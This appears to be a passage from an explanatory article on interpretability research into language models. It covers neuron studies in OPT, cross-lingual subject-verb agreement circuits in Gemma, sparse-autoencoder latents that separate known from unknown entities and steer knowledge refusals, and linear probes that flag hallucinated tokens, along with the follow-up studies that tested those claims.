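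Igor Tufanov, Karen Hambardzumyan, Ferrando and Voita used this method to build the open-source LM Transparency Tool, which makes the graphs interactive. A user enters a text and sees the important routes behind a prediction, without having to search through thousands of components that had no part in it. The user can then attribute a block's contribution to individual heads or neurons and see which words each of them promotes.

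### Neurons that detect, erase and count

In this work, a neuron is one of the intermediate values inside a feed-forward block. When it is active, it adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied neurons in OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons output exactly zero when inactive, so the group could record when each one fired. They loaded one layer at a time, which let them examine even the largest model on a single graphics processor.

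In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were "dead", meaning they never fired on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. Dead neurons were concentrated in the first half of the network and were more common in larger models. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in that text.

Many of the living neurons in that half detected specific tokens. A neuron counted as a detector if it fired at least 95% of the time on each of one to five tokens, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, and each usually detected variants of one word, like "weather" and "Weather". Together they covered more than 10,000 tokens, and different layers detected mostly different tokens. The group found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens.

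These detectors also seem to erase what they detect. One that fires on "school" promotes likely next words such as "district" and suppresses "school" itself. Over 80% of the token detectors suppressed their own triggers in this way. This makes sense because the model has to turn a representation of the current word into a prediction of the next. Voita and colleagues believed it was the first known mechanism specialised in removing information from the stream. But they inferred it by comparing the neurons' output vectors with the vocabulary, and did not test it by blocking the neurons.

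Other neurons responded to a token's position in the text. The group found them by computing the mutual information between position and firing:

$$I = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{p=1}^{T} \left[ f_p \log \frac{f_p}{f} + (1 - f_p) \log \frac{1 - f_p}{1 - f} \right]$$

Here $f_p$ is how often the neuron fires at position $p$, $f$ is how often it fires overall, and $T$ is 2,048 positions. If position makes no difference, $f_p$ always equals $f$ and the result is zero. The cut-off was 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons with regularly spaced ranges together covered every position. Larger models used less precise signals, such as whether a token came before or after some point.

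The 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons. It normalises its vectors after each block, whereas the other OPT models do so before. If a detail like that can remove the effect, the percentages probably describe OPT better than they describe language models in general.

### One number signal for two languages

In Ferrando's next study, *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, he and Costa-jussà (2024) used patching to investigate whether Gemma 2B, a small Google model, matches verbs to subjects in the same way in English and Spanish. Nanda encouraged them to turn the project into a paper.

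They patched values between sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural. In both languages, one attention head had the largest effect: head 7 in layer 13, which brings information about the subject to the position where the verb comes next. Its output varied mainly along one direction, with singular subjects on one side and plural subjects on the other. A few neurons in later feed-forward blocks read this signal. The most influential, neuron 2069 in layer 13, promotes plural verbs when its value is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. (Gemma's neurons, unlike OPT's, can take large negative values.)

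To check that the signal is shared, they took the direction $v$ from English sentences only and added it to the head's output $h$ in Spanish ones, or subtracted it:

$$h \leftarrow h \pm \alpha v$$

with the strength $\alpha$ tuned on separate examples. Adding the direction moved the average Spanish prediction from singular to plural, and subtracting it did the opposite. In one example, the ten likeliest next tokens at first included the singular verbs "era", "es" and "fue". After steering, the list had the plurals "son" and "eran" instead, while the other words hardly changed.

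The paper plots these effects as average logit differences and does not report how many sentences flipped, so some may not have. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the average prediction for plural subjects but only narrowed the gap for singular ones. The circuits also differed between languages, with layer 17 contributing more in Spanish, partly through a neuron that promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

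The steering result is still stronger evidence than two similar-looking circuits would be, because it does not depend on an exact list of parts. The circuit researchers find depends on the examples they use. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), researchers extracted 75 circuits for English subject-verb agreement from five models, using words of different frequencies. The circuits kept about 90% or more of each model's accuracy on average, but their connections differed even when the words came from the same frequency range.

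Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that two related languages and one model family can't establish a general rule. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the comparison to 29 languages, including four with no visible agreement in the forms tested.

### The Primer and what came after

By 2024 Ferrando had worked with both attribution and the study of internal mechanisms, two lines of research that often use different terms for the same thing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both in one notation. It divides the methods by purpose into those that locate the inputs or components behind a prediction and those that decode the information in a vector. It then catalogues known mechanisms by the part of the model where they occur and includes a guide to software.

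The Primer is mostly descriptive. It presents interpretability as useful for making models safer and fairer and for correcting their errors. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that popular attribution methods often give conflicting results, and that the matrix multiplication his own method, ALTI, uses to combine layers has drawn criticism for its simple assumptions.

All of this work used models that are now well behind the frontier. In March 2025 Anthropic applied a related method, attribution graphs, to a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These graphs also trace a prediction backwards and prune weak connections, but their nodes are easier to read. The researchers train a substitute for the feed-forward blocks that rebuilds their output from a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph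 runs from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". The researchers then test the account by suppressing or swapping features in the original model, which Information Flow Routes does not do. The graphs still hold attention weights fixed, so they don't explain why a head attended where it did. Anthropic also used them to study how Claude handles names it does not recognise.

A complete account of models' mechanisms is no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It made the change partly because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less, and partly because it needs to find out why models have misbehaved in real incidents. The team still does basic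 research on how models think and generalise. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

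## How language models register whether they know an entity

A chat model asked about Wilson Brown, the made-up player, can decline to answer or invent something. In the study he co-led as a MATS scholar, Ferrando looked for the internal signals behind that difference. His earlier work had dealt with attention heads and neurons, but here he and his colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find and study directions in the residual stream.

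### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A single entry in a model's internal vector rarely has a clear meaning. One explanation is that the model represents each concept as a direction and fits in many more concepts than the vector has entries. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) tries to recover these directions. It turns the vector $x$ into a much longer list of activation values, $a(x)$, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

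$$a(x) = \mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(x W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = a(x) W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The matrices $W$ and constants $b$ are learned. JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold $\theta$ to zero and leaves the others alone. Each entry in the list is a **latent**, with an activation value $a_j(x)$ and a fixed direction $d_j$. Training minimises

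$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second counts the active latents. The SAE therefore has to describe each vector with only a few directions, which makes it more likely that each one stands for something a person can recognise.

**Steering** works as in Ferrando's study of English and Spanish verbs, except that the group added a latent's direction to the residual stream:

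$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha d_j$$

This amounts to raising latent $j$ by $\alpha$. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction can influence that behaviour, at least at that strength.

### Latents for known and unknown names

The study used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 2 models. Its test entities were 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts. The group had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The group discarded entities in between.

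They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. A latent's separation score for unknown entities is

$$s_j^{\text{unknown}} = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

where $f_j$ is the fraction of entities in each group on which the latent is active. The score for known entities reverses the subtraction. A latent that fires on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones scores 0.60 for players. To find latents that work for every type of entity, the group ranked them by their lowest score across the four types, as in this invented example:

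| Latent | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Latent B ranks above latent A despite its lower average, because A hardly works for cities. The group also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of tokens in random text.

The best latents were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-entity latent fired on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The top unknown-entity latent fired on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

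As a further check, the group tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B and the known-entity latent on 6%. In Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with a different set of SAEs, the figures were 76% and 13.4%. The difference is clear, but in the smaller model the unknown-entity latent still missed almost half of the new songs. (Some titles may have appeared in the training data for other reasons.)

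Unfamiliar names also tend to consist of improbable tokens, so the latents might only be tracking improbability. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on ordinary web text and found almost no correlation between a latent's activation and the token's probability, at most 0.07 in any of the three models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on about one token in 200, and a signal that is almost always zero can hardly correlate strongly with a probability measured at every token.

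### Making a model refuse or answer

The group then tested whether the latents affect **knowledge refusal**, where a model declines to answer because it lacks information rather than for safety reasons. They put 100 questions about unknown entities of each type to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. They steered the model at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn.

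Without steering, the model refused some of the questions. Raising the unknown-entity latent brought refusals close to 100% for all four types, and also made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-entity latent reduced refusals slightly. In one case, it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. As a baseline, the group steered the model with ten random latents at the same layer and strength and averaged the results.

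They also tried the opposite of steering, removing the unknown-entity direction from every matrix that writes to the residual stream:

$$W_{\text{out}} \leftarrow W_{\text{out}} - W_{\text{out}}\, d^{\top} d$$

After this change, no part of the model can write along $d$, and refusals fell sharply. The drop is important evidence because it doesn't depend on steering the model strongly in any direction.

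The SAEs were trained on the base model, before any chat training, yet their directions also changed the chat model's behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused an existing mechanism for recognising entities. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, raising the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

### From the name to the answer

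When a model recalls a fact, early attention heads combine the parts of a name at the name's last token. Later heads carry facts from there to the position where the answer begins. The group confirmed this in Gemma 2 with activation patching. Given "Kawhi Leonard", one of the later heads promotes words like "Clippers" and "Raptors".

These fact-extracting heads paid much more attention to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent lowered their attention even when the name was known, and steering with the known-entity latent raised it. This partly explains why a head attends to a particular word, a question Information Flow Routes had to leave open. The latents probably affect attention through the name's key vector.

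To check whether other latents had the same effect, the group compared each top latent with ten random ones. The known-entity latent raised average attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma 2 models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one in Gemma 2 9B. In that model, the second-best unknown-entity latent lowered attention significantly more than nine. The claim that these directions play "a crucial role" in attention is therefore less well supported for the 9B model.

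A model can recognise a name and still get the answer wrong. The group looked for a separate sign of such errors in chat models, just before the answer begins and only where the model had not refused. They ranked latents by a t-statistic, which measures how much a latent's average activation differs between right and wrong answers, relative to the spread. The highest-ranked latent in the chat version of the older Gemma 2B model also fires on phrases about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation".

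This uncertainty latent was higher on a randomly chosen wrong answer than on a randomly chosen right one 73.2% of the time (its **AUROC**), compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is real but weak. The test left out basketball players because the model refused almost every question about them.

### Self-knowledge or familiarity?

On the page for their conference talk, Ferrando and colleagues write that the entity latents show "that models can have self-knowledge", meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. In the paper, they write more cautiously that the finding "suggests that models might" have it. They add that the result does not imply other forms of self-knowledge, and that this form may be specific to recalling facts.

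The labels are one reason for caution, because a model may guess a song's genre or a city's country without knowing anything else about it, or know an entity well but miss the few facts in the test. The group accepted this noise because they only needed a reasonable separation between known and unknown entities. But models usually know facts about famous names, so the labels can't be used to tell whether a latent tracks fame or knowledge.

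In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles names. In their account, "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks something, and features for familiar entities switch them off. The name "Michael Jordan" switches them off, but the unknown name "Michael Batkin" does not. When the researchers activated the familiar-entity features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport.

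They then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the familiar-entity features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer, so recognising the name had evidently been enough for it to give a false answer.

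Lindsey and colleagues describe their results as corroborating the entity study, but some of the results fit it less well. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal values. They conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured familiarity and accuracy on the same names. The study covers four Polish chat models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, and famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. Instead of looking for particular latents, Brzezinka measured how concentrated the activity of a layer's neurons was. One measure, the inverse participation ratio, is

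$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. It is high when a few neurons account for most of the activity.

The better of two such measures separated famous from invented names with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in every model. It separated famous from obscure real names equally well, so the signal is not just a reaction to odd strings. However, the smallest model answered every sampled question correctly for only 6 of the 42 famous athletes, and the largest for 33, even under the more lenient of two marking schemes. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then made up achievements.

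The models also made almost no use of the signal. Two thirds of the 2,520 sampled answers about athletes concerned obscure or invented people, yet they included only two refusals and one hedged reply. A model can evidently tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones without learning to act on the difference. Brzezinka did not steer the models, so the study does not directly test the causal claims about Gemma. It suggests that "familiarity" describes the signal better than "self-knowledge".

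### Normal activations barely change refusals

The steering tests used values of $\alpha$ between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the vectors they changed. The paper's examples show that the effect can be erratic. Without steering, Gemma invented a birthplace when asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born. It declined to answer at strengths of 200 to 400, but at 500 it called him a professional soccer player, and at higher strengths some of its replies began with nonsense.

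In October 2026, Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two latents at the values they normally take. They paired questions about known and unknown entities, copied a latent's value from the unknown case into the known one, and measured how much of the natural difference in refusals came with it:

$$\rho = \frac{r_{k \leftarrow u} - r_k}{r_u - r_k}$$

Here $r_k$ and $r_u$ are the refusal rates for known and unknown entities, and $r_{k \leftarrow u}$ is the rate for known entities with the copied value. If the model refuses 10% of known cases and 70% of unknown ones, and copying raises the 10% to 13%, then $\rho$ is 3/60, or 0.05. (These numbers are invented.)

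Che and Li reproduced both the separation of known from unknown entities and the strong steering effect. But copying natural values transferred only a small fraction of the difference, and refusals increased only when they pushed the unknown-entity latent beyond its normal range. Gemma answers more accurately when a question uses an entity's common name rather than a rare alias, but copying the known-entity latent's value from the common name to the alias did not recover that advantage. The same kind of test detected an effect for a separate refusal direction, so the method can find one.

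This is the most serious challenge to the entity study, though it doesn't refute all of it. In that study, removing the direction from the whole model reduced refusals, whereas Che and Li changed the latent only at the name. Other parts of the model may write along the same direction elsewhere, and the information may be spread over more than one latent. When Che and Li instead used the average difference between known and unknown vectors, copying it had a strong effect in Llama but a weak one in Gemma, where removing it had a larger effect. The single latents are therefore good markers of familiarity and effective for steering the model, but they are probably not the main mechanism behind Gemma's refusals.

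Other attempts gave mixed results. Che and Li cite a 2026 study by Galeone and colleagues, which found that detecting invented entities and steering refusals could involve different directions. They also cite Vicentino's replication on Qwen models. In that replication, steering one feature did not make the model's confidence more accurate, but removing several features increased hallucination, which fits the original account better.

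### Scoring each token as the model writes

The entity latents respond to a name in a short question. Long answers are harder, because invented dates, people and citations can appear anywhere among correct ones. Obeso and colleagues addressed this in September 2025, in the follow-up that Obeso led with Andy Arditi. Their detector is a **linear probe**, which computes a score for each token $i$:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

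where $h_i$ is the token's vector near the end of the network, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe uses vectors the model has computed anyway, so it can flag a token as it appears at almost no extra cost.

To get labeled examples for the probes, the group collected thousands of long answers to questions about topics such as medicine, law and famous people. Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the names, dates, numbers and citations in these answers and checked each one using web search. Anything it found to be false or could not verify counted as hallucinated.

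Only the last digits of "born in 2002" may be wrong, so labelling every token as an error would give the probe some wrong labels. Training therefore shifted gradually from using every token's score to using only the highest score in each entity. The group also trained versions of the probe with adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

They compared the probes with three measures of uncertainty. Token entropy is high when the model considers many different next tokens plausible. Perplexity is high when the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote. Semantic entropy samples ten continuations, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the groups are spread. These are the AUROC scores (the paper calls them AUC) for Llama 3.3 70B:

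| Test | Token entropy | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical and mathematical questions were not part of the training data. The mathematics result is surprising because those answers contain few of the names and dates that the probe was trained to classify. The advantage on short answers is less consistent than it appears in the table. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, plain token entropy scored 0.94 on trivia, above the linear probe's 0.92.

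Adapters can worsen the performance of the model they monitor. Without any constraint, they cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on a general knowledge test from 70.9% to 63.4%. Penalizing changes to the model's predictions raised the score to 71.2% and kept nearly all of the gain in detection.

Errors in the labels limit how far any of these scores can be trusted. A human checker agreed with the automatic label for 84% of entities in a sample of only 50. The group also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Obeso and colleagues also note that many errors are false relations between real things, which a detector of invented entities may miss.

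The detector is not ready for practical use either. On long factual answers, the best probe for the 70B model caught 72% of hallucinated entities but wrongly flagged 10% of correct ones. The group also used a probe to interrupt the model and have it say that it did not know. On a set of difficult factual questions, this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 27.9% to 50.4% but cut the share attempted from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and right answers from about 21 to 10.

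When the group asked the models whether a sentence they had written contained a hallucination, the AUROC on long answers was only 0.58 to 0.68, well below that of the probes trained on the models' vectors. But a probe trained on one model also worked on text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In that setting the probe must be detecting something about the text itself or about what the monitoring model knows, because it has no access to the writing model's uncertainty.

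Ferrando had a smaller role in this work than in the entity study. According to the statement of contributions, he experimented with early approaches to labelling tokens, helped create the final dataset, implemented some of the baselines and took an active part in writing the paper.

### Why probes replaced SAE latents

Obeso and colleagues cite the entity latents as earlier work but do not seem to explain why they chose probes instead. Plausible practical reasons are that a probe can be trained directly on labelled hallucinations and doesn't need an SAE for every model. Other results had also made SAEs less attractive for this kind of task. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point to two large evaluations in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting known concepts or steering with them. They argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has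 specified in advance. The entity study partly fits this description, since the researchers chose the distinction between known and unknown entities in advance, but not the latents that expressed it.

Researchers still use SAEs to study hallucination. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAE latents with raw vectors for detecting hallucinations in models that answer from retrieved documents. In Llama 2 7B, the two worked about equally well when the detector could use many dimensions, but the latents concentrated the signal in fewer. One latent in Llama 2 13B consistently fired on invented opening hours and ratings, so a researcher can learn much more about the error from it than from a single probe score. *HalluSAE* (2026) likewise links individual latents to types of mistake, such as shifted numbers and confused entities.

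*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) builds on Ferrando's latents, under the name "recognition latents", in a method for making a model forget chosen subjects rather than for detecting hallucinations.
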